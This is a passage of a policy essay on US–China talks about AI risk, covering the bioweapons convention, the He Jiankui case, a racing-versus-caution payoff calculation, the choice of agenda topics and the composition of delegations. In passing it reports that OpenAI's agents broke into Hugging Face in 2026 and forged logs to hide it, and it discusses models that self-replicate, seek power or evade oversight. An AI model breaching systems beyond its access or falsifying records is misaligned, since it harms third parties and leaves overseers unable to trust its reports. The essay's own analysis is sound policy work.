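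The objections that the protocol would reveal too little and that it would reveal too much are compatible, because honest companies would have exposed their secrets at declared sites while a cheat worked somewhere else. The United States also had military secrets to protect. That September, *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had been running undisclosed biodefense projects, including one that involved building a copy of a Soviet germ bomb.

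The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China took an active part in the negotiations and regretted their failure. China could express this regret without giving anything up, because the American refusal also spared it from admitting inspectors.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that the lack of inspections undermined the convention. Richard Guthrie, who writes CBW Events, credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared. Both judgments may be right. A ban without inspectors can make a weapon disreputable, which is enough to deter most governments, while doing very little to stop one that has decided to cheat.

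### The American offer of AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal surprised specialists because American governments had resisted binding verification for 24 years. Fluegel, writing in early December, urged them to treat it as a political opening, even though no expert expected AI to solve the verification problem by itself. He noted that Russia had called the proposal "brilliant".

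Not much followed. In October the United States (2025), in a statement to a UN committee, described a "suite" of tools instead of a "system". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a skeptical account by someone who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, describes the delegates' meeting in December. The Americans brought no working paper but held a lunchtime event on the 15th. There Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed uses for AI such as helping governments fill in the yearly forms, flagging worrying research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He said AI might "possibly" support verification eventually. When he returned to verification at the end of his speech, he called for new thinking but did not mention AI.

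CBW Events (2025) saw DiNanno's presence more favorably, as a sign of high-level attention, though many aspects of the idea were unresolved. Despite its praise, Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting that same week.

By August 2026 the proposal had had no visible effect on the negotiations. When that month's session opened, the only working paper was from Iran, on another subject, and the American delegation was raising questions about the words "legally binding" in the passage on verification. Delegates did agree on most of a list of verification topics that a future group might discuss. They have one more week of talks, from 7 to 11 December, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists export controls among the issues still deeply contested.

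Better software would not have changed this. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI cannot create a regime that the convention's members have not agreed to. A model could compare shipping records with scientific papers and flag a laboratory that looks unusual, but inspectors would still have to visit it, and the members have never agreed to let them in. A government accused on the basis of an American model's output would also want to know who had trained the model.

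### The gene-editing norm and He Jiankui

Codes and norms are hard to evaluate because nobody can count the experiments that scientists decided not to do. Human gene editing is a rare case in which a norm was tested publicly. In December 2015, the US academies of science and medicine, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society held a summit on the technology in Washington. The organizing committee declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed on the particular use. No government signed the statement, and the committee did not say who would decide when its conditions had been met.

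He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen who had trained at Rice and Stanford, went ahead regardless. In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that he had edited embryos to resist HIV and that twin girls had been born. A third child was born in 2019. He claimed to be acting responsibly and cited a 2017 report by the American academies, which had described strict conditions for possible future trials. China's 2003 guidelines already barred what he did but carried no criminal penalty.

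The norm did not prevent the births or lead anyone to warn the public. Several American scientists knew about He Jiankui's plan or the pregnancy beforehand, and some told him they disapproved. But the 2015 statement gave them no one to report to, and scientists normally keep colleagues' unpublished work confidential.

The norm was more useful once the experiment became public. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned it within a day or so, and the organizers of the Hong Kong summit called it irresponsible. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, after finding that he had forged ethical review papers. Prosecutors had to charge him with practicing medicine illegally, because China had no law against what he had done. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

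China might have punished He Jiankui even without an international statement, because he had embarrassed the government and broken its guidelines. But the Chinese Academy of Sciences had co-hosted the summit that set the norm, which made it easier for Chinese scientists and officials to condemn him without seeming to give in to foreigners.

### After Wuhan

The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in December 2019 in Wuhan, where Yuan's institute held a large collection of bat coronavirus samples. Emails released later show that in February 2020 Le Duc, a friend of Yuan's, urged him to review the institute's coronavirus research thoroughly and suggested questions to examine. The workshops should have made this kind of difficult exchange possible. In April Yuan told Chinese state television that there was no way the virus had come from his institute.

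By then both governments were using the question of where the virus came from for political purposes. In March a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. In April Trump said he had seen evidence for a laboratory origin, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ended a grant that had paid for some of the Wuhan institute's work. The US Education Department demanded records of Galveston's dealings with the Wuhan laboratory. In China, researchers needed official approval before publishing on the origin of the virus. Scientists in either country who kept in touch with old contacts in the other now risked an investigation.

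In early 2021 a team of international and Chinese experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) judged a laboratory accident extremely unlikely to be the source of COVID-19. The WHO's director-general thought the team had not examined that possibility enough. That July China rejected a second phase of the investigation, which would have included audits of Wuhan laboratories. The origin is still unknown. Many virologists favor natural spread from animals. American intelligence agencies have disagreed among themselves, and in January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence. A WHO advisory group reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident without data that China had not supplied.

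The United States tightened its restrictions even though the evidence had not changed. In 2023 the US health department barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years. In April 2025 the NIH cut off institutions in China from its controlled-access databases, which hold sensitive genetic and health data. An executive order in May 2025 ended federal funding in China for dangerous gain-of-function research, which could make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious. The order may reduce the risk of an accident in American-funded research, but it also removes one of the few reasons Chinese laboratories had to show Americans how they worked.

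Some cooperation survived. The 1979 US–China science and technology agreement lapsed in August 2024 after two short extensions, but in December the governments signed a protocol renewing it for five years. The renewed agreement is much narrower, covering basic research between government agencies and leaving out critical and emerging technologies such as AI. It also adds terms on researchers' safety and data sharing. Biologists in the two countries still publish together. The Tianjin guidelines were drafted a year into the pandemic, though the idea for them was older.

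### What AI negotiators can borrow

Scientists can agree on principles while their governments quarrel, provided that the principles require little sacrifice and both governments quietly approve. The Tianjin drafters had that approval, and they could draw on a profession with shared standards. AI researchers have such a profession too, since they read the same papers and attend the same conferences. But competing companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier models, so a code written only by academics would leave out many of the people whose participation matters most. It would also be wise to keep either government from adopting the text as its own, given what happened in Geneva in 2026.

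Norms can make it easier to punish an act even when they fail to prevent it. He Jiankui went to prison because he was one man within reach of a court, his experiment became public, and his government gained nothing from it. A reckless AI researcher or a small firm would meet those conditions. A leading company whose models the state relies on might not, and an intelligence service certainly would not. Punishment also comes too late for some harms. Nobody can undo an edit in a living child or recall an open-weight model after strangers have copied it. A code for AI should therefore specify whom people can warn if they learn of a dangerous plan.

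Inspection fails when forbidden work looks like permitted work and is easy to hide. Both are true of using an AI model, since a company testing its own defenses and an intruder preparing an attack may give a model the same instructions, and either can do it on rented servers. Training a frontier model is harder to hide because it takes a data center that draws as much electricity as a city. The convention's record is therefore a good reason to distrust promises about how the other side will use AI, but a weaker reason to give up on checking the largest training runs. Inspecting either use or training would still raise fears about exposing company secrets.

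The COVID-19 dispute broke some professional ties between American and Chinese scientists, but others outlasted political trust even after blame had become useful. Suspicion of an accident was enough to break ties, although nobody has shown that one happened. The ties that broke were mostly those that involved the suspected laboratory or depended on American money. Scientists from both countries still wrote the Tianjin guidelines in the middle of the dispute. They could do so because the guidelines were a general code, written with a third party, that exposed nobody to blame.

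It is less certain why the laboratory ties broke. The fight over blame may have broken them, or the wider rivalry might have ended them within a few more years anyway. American prosecutors had been investigating scientists with Chinese links since 2018. Either explanation would also apply to AI, where the rivalry is at least as strong and the engineers who could best explain a serious incident would work for the company under suspicion. When Le Duc had to ask Yuan his questions, an honest answer might already have been dangerous for Yuan to give. AI companies and their governments could agree, before anyone is accused, which records a developer must preserve after an incident and who may see them.

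## Choosing subjects on which both governments want the same thing

A government gains from breaking into foreign networks whether or not the other side does the same. It may resent the other's spying, but giving up its own would not stop the other's, so neither government offered to give up espionage in 2015. An escaped pathogen, by contrast, sickens people in both countries and helps nobody. People choosing subjects for AI talks would like to find risks of this second kind.

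Both governments seem to want to prevent loss of control over AI. Neither wants a system that ignores its operators, and one that copied itself across the internet would not stop at a border. But pathogens escape from laboratories whose work governments wanted and paid for. The work that makes such an accident possible benefits whoever does it, even though the accident hurts everyone. Risky virus research might bring a laboratory some publications and a head start on a vaccine, whereas both governments expect wealth and military strength from frontier AI. They are therefore tempted to continue developing it, as they are tempted to continue spying, and whether either government holds back depends largely on how likely it thinks loss of control is.

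### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose each government either races, training the most capable models as fast as it can, or takes care and accepts some delay. If both take care, each gets 3. A government that races alone gets 4, unless it loses control of what it builds, in which case it loses 6. Call the probability of that p. On average, racing alone pays

4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p

Racing beats shared caution only if its payoff exceeds 3, which requires p to be below 0.1. At a 5 percent risk, the payoff from racing is 3.5, so a government that cares nothing for the other country's people would race. At 20 percent, the payoff is 2, and even that government would prefer caution.

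The threshold of 0.1 comes from the invented payoffs. If losing control means a loss of L instead of 6, the threshold is 1/(4 + L), so a loss of 96 lowers it to 0.01. Two officials can therefore accept the same probability and still disagree about whether caution is justified, if one imagines a week of internet disruption and the other the end of humanity. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), a collection of public statements, quotes the American congressman Don Beyer, who would not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance of humanity ending. With the gains assumed here, a risk that small would justify caution only if the loss were about 250 times what the winner of the race stood to gain.

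Both governments will therefore want caution only if they hold similar beliefs about the risk. If Washington puts the risk at 5 percent and Beijing at 20, Beijing would prefer shared caution and Washington would race, although both face the same danger. Test results that brought the two estimates together would change what one government wants without requiring it to make a concession. This is a good reason to spend the early sessions on evidence instead of drafting.

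Each government also needs some confidence that the other is being careful. Suppose that a government which holds back while its rival races gets only 1 if nothing goes wrong, that each gets 2 when both race, and that the risk is p however many are racing. A careful government then falls behind and still suffers any accident its rival causes. If it is certain that the rival will race, it does better to race too at any p below 1. If it is unsure, the confidence it needs depends on p:

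| Chance that racing ends in loss of control | Confidence in the other side's caution that makes one's own worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5% | No level is enough |
| 12% | More than 81% |
| 20% | More than 44% |
| 50% | More than 11% |

The assumption that a second racer adds no danger weakens the case for caution. If each racer instead creates a separate risk, caution is the better choice when p is above 12.5 percent, whatever the rival does.

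No government decides this way, but judging by this arithmetic, talks could be useful if they narrowed the disagreement about p, showed each side what the other is doing, or found less burdensome precautions. If shared caution were worth 3.8 instead of 3, racing would be the better choice only when p was below 2 percent. Talks about better tests or more secure computers therefore need much less agreement about the danger than talks about slowing down.

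### How much both governments fear losing control

Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which mentions "unintended issues of control" at the frontier of AI. But 26 other countries and the European Union signed it too, and it isn't binding. Texts written for a domestic audience are better evidence of what a government wants, because nobody writes them to please the other side. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 standard for companies that offer generative AI, issued by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. Under the standard, companies should be cautious with models that can deceive humans or copy or modify themselves. In September 2024 the same committee warned in its AI Safety Governance Framework that AI might one day seek power and try to take control from people. Preventing loss of control is one of the principles in the second version,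 published a year later.

These warnings are vaguer than the rules around them. Under the 2024 standard, companies should pay attention to self-replication, but they must suspend a user who enters three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in a day.

American officials have been just as cautious. In 2024 four senators from both parties recommended that congressional committees assess how likely and how dangerous artificial general intelligence was. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, welcomes both and lists their main concerns as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, national security, military uses and malicious use, a list that does not include loss of control.

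Scientists have gone further through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which have brought together senior researchers from China and Western countries since 2023. Participants have included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. At their Beijing meeting in 2024, they proposed red lines for AI development. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, these would bar systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists a further meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, on systems whose aims diverge from those of their makers.

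Most people who attend such meetings are already worried, so their statements show that distinguished scientists in both countries share a fear, but not how many others do. Wasil and Durgin's collection has the same bias. They say they looked for statements acknowledging extreme risks and did not search systematically. They found Chinese scientists writing about an "intelligence explosion" and about machines that might harm people to protect themselves, but the collection does not show how common these views are among the officials who would have to act on them.

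The most recent evidence comes from the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, which the two sides described differently. Xi spoke of keeping AI as a whole under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a television interview in which Bessent mentioned only military decisions and said that AI should not act autonomously in major operations. The two accounts overlap only on military use, and requiring an officer to approve every strike would not stop a commercial model from copying itself out of a data center.

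Trump's reason for announcing joint guardrails, as quoted by the American broadcaster NPR, was that super intelligence "may be too super". A day earlier, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, he had told the Asia-Pacific summit that the technology was almost entirely positive and that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. Someone who believes both things could consistently favor a bilateral agreement, but probably not a burdensome one.

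### Neither side offers to slow down

Neither government has said it will slow its own developers. In the interview about military AI, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. China has a different reason to keep going, since a pause would leave it in second place. Kimmel compares this to nuclear weapons, where Beijing seems to be building towards parity before it will discuss limits.

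*Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs article by a participant in unofficial talks, cites estimates from May 2026 of how far China trails the United States in AI. The US government's testing center put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, and the research group Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at around seven months. If the United States made its companies wait several months for safety reviews while China did not, most of the American lead would disappear, so Geopolitechs expects Washington to press China to adopt similar reviews.

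To Beijing, that looks like a request from the country that is ahead to slow down. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers think Washington proposes guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large. Some Chinese experts also ask why the United States should lead the discussion on safety when it has no basic federal AI law, and why it does not restrain its own companies first.

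Chinese officials who suspect that the United States wants to use the talks to contain China can find support in American writing. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", with modest constraints on the United States. He also supports tighter controls on exports to China. These officials could read his position as containment even if he sincerely fears an accident.

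Both governments most likely want to avoid losing control of AI, since each has acknowledged the danger, or something close to it, in domestic texts. There is much less evidence that either would give up anything valuable to avoid it. On the invented numbers, both behave like governments that put p below the threshold, or that do not expect the other to hold back. Their racing does not show which explanation is right, because a government that feared an accident but distrusted its rival would also race. New evidence about the danger would help only in the first case.

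### What the documents have in common

Several researchers have looked for subjects the two governments could discuss despite this distrust. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents written for domestic audiences, which they collected in April 2024. The documents included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that accompany new models. The researchers read them in the original languages, labeled 430 passages by the risk or remedy discussed, and judged how similarly the two countries understood each one.

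| Agreement | Risks | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users who know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Fragility under unusual conditions; bias; unexplained decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
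| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and compute; liability; pilot schemes |

The two governments agreed most on subjects where they least need each other's cooperation. For example, a Chinese rule that makes an app explain its recommendations protects Chinese users whatever Washington does. The dangers that cross borders were in the middle row, under dangerous capabilities. Both countries worried about chemical and biological weapons and about AI-written malware, although the weapons came up more in American documents. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that replicate themselves or evade oversight, but much more discussion of such models on the American side.

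The sample limits how much we can conclude from these grades. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order that Trump has since revoked. Of the 241 Chinese passages, 115 came from companies. The study therefore partly compares Biden's White House with firms like Alibaba and Tencent. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge their reliance on the Biden order and warn that common ground is not necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable.

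They still recommend that official talks cover testing models for dangerous capabilities and keeping advanced models away from non-state actors. A separate forum, without national security on its agenda, could discuss standards for ordinary commercial products. Unofficial dialogues could explore newer ideas, such as rules for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute.

Even when both governments want a safety problem solved, working on it together can be dangerous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines four risks: joint work might make AI more capable in general, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or let the rival plant a hidden weakness in a shared system.

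They then apply these four tests to four areas of work, using argument rather than experiment. They judge verification research and the writing of common protocols to be less risky. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, and much verification research is about how to confirm a claim about a system without improving the system. Shared infrastructure looks riskier because computers bought for safety research can also be used to train dangerous models.

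Model evaluations look riskier too, although both governments favor them. To find the most harm a model can do, testers must elicit its full abilities, and the techniques for doing so can also make the model more useful. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts suspect joint testing would let American intelligence inspect Chinese companies, and that access to a model's weights and code would therefore cross a red line.

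Bucknall and colleagues rank kinds of cooperation by how safe they are to discuss. They do not assess how much good each kind would do, so the safest subjects may not be the ones that most need discussing.

### Kimmel's poll

In a poll published shortly before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel put both questions to seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and to six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. They rated twelve possible subjects from 1 to 5, once for feasibility (the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress) and once for value (how much the subject mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI). Kimmel drew some of the subjects from the study by Siddiqui and colleagues and others from news coverage of the planned dialogue.

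Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it could happen. The former officials rated only two subjects more than 50 percent feasible: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached an understanding, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every subject and considered the subjects more urgent.

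When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four subjects led:

- the risk that models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks specific to non-state actors
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk

Software repair is missing from this list though it is feasible, which suggests that respondents thought it less important. No subject about loss of control is on it either. Kimmel suggests that the first three subjects did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and because the two governments' interests generally align.

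Thirteen respondents are too few to support firm conclusions. If one official had changed a score from 2 to 4, the officials' average would have moved by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel found the respondents through his own professional contacts and some referrals, so they may share his outlook. All the officials were American, so their feasibility scores include guesses about what Beijing would accept. The officials may also be too pessimistic because they spent years in talks that disappointed them, while the other respondents may be too optimistic because they are giving their time to talks that they presumably hope will succeed.

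The poll is more useful for the disagreement it records between the people who worry most about AI accidents and the people who know how Chinese officials negotiate. The two groups expect quite different things from the same meeting, and an agenda drawn up by either alone would probably miss what the other knows. The unofficial participants would likely propose subjects that officials could not follow through on, while the officials might settle for subjects that are easy because they matter little.

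### One Chinese word for safety and security

Talks on a well-chosen subject can still fail if the two sides understand its name differently. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". When China's state news agency reported Xi's remarks in Shenzhen, Global Times quoted him as calling for protection against the "safety risks" of AI, while Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted the same sentence with "security risks". An American reader might take "safety risks" to mean a model that misbehaves and "security risks" to mean spies.

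Chinese and American participants have brought different concerns to talks on AI safety, and better translation would not fix this. Geopolitechs describes discussions in which the Chinese participants wanted to talk about content rules, the registration of models, copyright and American chip restrictions, while the Americans wanted to talk about models that deceive people or act outside their instructions. Siddiqui and colleagues found a similar difference in testing. A Chinese state-linked institute checked whether models would give out information on hazardous chemicals, but it classed this with gambling and pornography as illegal content. American evaluators tested whether a model made it easier to build a weapon than an ordinary internet search would. Two delegations could therefore announce that both countries test for chemical risks without realizing that the tests measure different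 things.

Cyber negotiators had the same trouble. In 2011 China and Russia proposed a United Nations code of conduct for "information security". It called for states to cooperate against both attacks on networks and online material that threatened political stability. The United States preferred the term "cybersecurity", by which it meant protecting networks, not policing what people said on them. At the end of 2014, Chinese regulators told banks to buy "secure and controllable" technology. American companies feared they would have to surrender their source code or lose the business to Chinese suppliers.

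Xi used the phrase "secure and controllable" again in July 2026, in a speech in Shanghai on AI. Kimmel warns that such words may refer to protecting users, or to protecting China's technology industry from foreign threats. If American negotiators sign a statement in favor of controllable AI, Chinese officials may later cite it to justify excluding American models.

The word "safety" is politically difficult in Washington. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the administration has dropped the word from the name of the government's AI testing center. An American delegation may therefore avoid the word, even though it best describes the subject of the talks.

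The simplest remedy is to define a subject by specific events instead of general terms. Delegations could ask whether both governments want to prevent a model from copying its own weights to an outside server without permission, or from giving working instructions for a nerve agent. Officials who disagree about the meaning of *anquan* can still answer these questions. The red lines that scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024 could supply some examples, though "seeking power" would need to be defined more precisely before anyone could test for it.

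### Comparing the candidate subjects

The candidates differ less in whether both sides fear the harm than in what each would have to give up to prevent it.

| Subject | What both governments want | Where their interests divide |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | No machine decides to launch | Very little, until talks extend to other weapons |
| Biological misuse | No terrorist gets help with a pathogen | Each suspects the other's state research |
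| Cyber misuse | No criminal shuts down a hospital or power grid | Both governments use the same tools |
| Non-state actors in general | Dangerous models stay out of criminal hands | China's companies publish most of their models |
| Loss of control | Operators can always stop their systems | Slowing down could cost either side the race |

Nuclear command is the easiest subject to agree on because each government would keep humans in charge even if the other did not. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that when Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in 2024, the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, not the policy. Such an agreement requires few concessions and is durable, but it changes little. Bessent's November claim covers "major" military operations, where both countries' armed forces may want machines that react faster than people. A commitment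 to human control over these operations would restrict the armed forces more, but no published text defines "major".

Biological misuse of AI is the subject on which the two governments' interests come closest to their shared interest in containing an escaped pathogen. A developer whose model refuses to help someone make a virus suffers only a little inconvenience and loses few paying customers. The two sides could compare how they train models to refuse and how they test the result, without exchanging the dangerous answers. Going into detail would still be hard, because a list of questions that a model must never answer would itself be useful to weapon makers, and American intelligence agencies already suspect China of using civilian toxin research as a cover. There is also a small sign that Beijing may give the subject less attention than Washington does. Siddiqui and colleagues note that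 a draft of TC260's 2024 standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons and that a later draft left it out.

Cyber misuse is a harder subject because governments are among the main users of the skills involved. Xiao proposes a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable AI-enabled operations and an agreed list of protected infrastructure. The infrastructure list would revive the mutual ban that Chinese interviewees had found attractive in 2015, but it would raise the same fear of undetected cheating. Repairing open-source software avoids that problem, as companies and agencies in both countries run the same programs. But an intelligence agency that reports a flaw loses a way into its targets' computers. Sharing defensive tools is also difficult. When Anthropic found that its Mythos model could discover unknown software flaws, it gave 150 organizations in 15 countries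 access to strengthen their defenses. MacCarthy and Schonander report that none of them was Chinese, and that offering Chinese institutions access had become too toxic in American politics even to put on the agenda.

Xiao ranks misuse by non-state actors as the most promising area for early cooperation, and Bessent named it as the purpose of the talks in May. Despite this agreement, there is a dispute over open-weight models. Chinese companies release most of their models with open weights to spread them around the world, and Beijing would see pressure to stop as an attempt to hold back its industry. The Trump administration has encouraged American open models too. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore suggest that the two sides set aside the question of whether to publish such models and work on making them harder to misuse, which is an unsolved technical problem. This is sensible, though for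 now it leaves open the main route by which criminals get capable models.

Xiao would add the effects of AI on children, jobs and education, because the governments could easily show goodwill on these subjects. But each country can protect its children without the other's help, and discussing these subjects would leave less time for dangers that cross borders.

Loss of control belongs on the agenda as long as the talks begin with precautions that barely slow either side down. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues explain that Washington benefited from making an accidental Soviet launch less likely, and that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Some AI precautions may be similarly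 safe to share. A company that learns how to keep an agent inside its test environment loses little if a Chinese competitor learns it too. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, so neither government can dismiss the problem as imaginary.

The two sides could start with methods that each would be content to see the other use, such as tests for unauthorized copying and procedures for shutting down an agent that leaves its environment. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would not qualify. It also makes the model a better product and a better weapon, so its owner will want to keep it secret. Neither government has yet accepted a reason to discuss slowing AI development, but they would have one if the results of the copying tests alarmed them both.

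## Choosing who takes part and what they may tell each other

A delegation needs someone who has run a test for unauthorized copying before it can share one, and most of those people work for companies. Governments can make commitments, but companies, universities and specialist groups know far more about what frontier models do. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap". Negotiators on cyber and biosecurity faced the same gap, though they had more ways to work around it.

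### Who holds the facts

Many companies can see the same hackers at work. Mandiant could compare the traces that one group left on dozens of victims' computers, and Microsoft can look for the same tools on the networks that run its security software. These companies did not carry out the intrusions, so a government can check one company's account against another's. Even more people can observe biological risks. A laboratory knows what it grows, a company that makes synthetic DNA knows what its customers order, and doctors will see patients if a pathogen escapes, whatever the laboratory admits.

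The developer of a frontier model usually holds the logs and unpublished test results, and it also built the system under suspicion, but it may still be slow to find out what happened. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI's technical report says OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times, says the agents had forged logs to hide what they had done. If Beijing had asked Washington about the attack on 18 July, an honest American official could not have named the culprit. The developer of an open-weight model does not even have logs from the copies other people run.

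Governments often lack the facts, so they need to protect the engineers who have them and decide which official hears from those engineers. They can also invite the companies, although diplomats do not usually do this. Edelman says in the Brookings podcast that "intergovernmental", in UN language, generally means a meeting without companies or civil society.

### What companies owe their governments

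Chinese officials can demand more from their companies, at least on paper. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that a company offering generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to file documents and complete a security assessment before launch. Regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. But these duties apply to services for the public, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. China's latest safety framework mentions models that deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is only guidance.

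American companies have fewer duties. President Trump's June 2026 order created pre-release reviews of new models' cyber abilities, but companies take part voluntarily. By early September the administration had not published the criteria.

The handling of software flaws shows the difference most clearly. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of software and network equipment to report a newly discovered flaw to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid anyone to share details of an undisclosed flaw with foreigners other than the product's maker. Late that year, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, and the company told the program's foreign developers without promptly telling the ministry. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months. American companies have no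 general duty to tell the US government about the flaws they find.

A Chinese engineer may not be free to answer Americans' questions, and an American official may be unable to get the information Chinese participants ask for. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect Chinese participants in unofficial talks to have closer government ties than Americans, which may limit what they can say. They give the example of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which builds advanced models with state funding. They would still invite such people, as the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons invited Soviet scientists with similar ties.

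The imbalance also affects a proposal the United States floated before the September talks. According to an unnamed source quoted by The Korea Times, Washington wanted AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. An American laboratory could agree to this on its own, but a Chinese one would probably want permission from Beijing first.

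### Two accounts of Geneva

Americans often cite the Geneva meeting of May 2024 as a warning about sending the wrong people. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Washington brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* describes the Chinese participants as non-technical people from the foreign ministry.

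The official lists do not quite fit either description. According to the White House (2024), the Chinese delegation came from six bodies:

- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet and AI services
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
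- the Communist Party's foreign affairs office

The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Its leaders, Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center, worked on technology policy, but neither had trained as an engineer. The Chinese chair, Yang Tao, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania.

China's account lists the same six bodies. But neither government named most of the people who attended, and the Chinese technology ministries may have sent staff from their international offices. If they did, Singer is right about who attended, but R Street is still wrong about which bodies sent them.

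According to the Chinese account, translated by Geopolitechs, both sides presented their views on AI risks, and China argued that the United Nations should lead on global rules. China also expressed a "stern stance" on American restrictions. Officials from the Commerce Department, which administers American export controls, were there to hear it. Chinese scholars quoted in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), a state media report, treat those restrictions as the main obstacle to cooperation.

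PBS's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) reported that the Americans raised their own complaints about China's misuse of AI.

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who attended the talks. They said the Chinese dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. They also said the American delegation had high hopes, although Global Times notes that US officials had told the press beforehand that they expected no concrete agreements.

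Former US officials disagree about why the Chinese reacted as they did. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Beijing regarded loss of control as abstract because its companies concentrated on practical uses of AI. Daniel Remler, a State Department official who took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were so uninterested or uninformed, since their technologists follow American work closely. More Chinese engineers might have improved the discussion if Sullivan is right, but if Remler is, they would probably have come with the same instructions as the diplomats and raised export controls too.

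Better preparation would help in either case. Before a meeting, the governments could exchange lists of participants and questions, and match each participant with a counterpart who does similar work. They would then know beforehand if one side wanted to discuss chips and the other wanted to discuss losing control of AI models.

### The Treasury in charge

R Street also objects to the Treasury leading for the United States in 2026. It argues that the Treasury is suited to tariffs and currencies but "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". It fears that finance officials will negotiate formal commitments because these look good at a summit. The New York talks in September did little to address this objection. According to China Daily, Bessent's main colleague there was the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, and the article mentions no technology official on either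 side.

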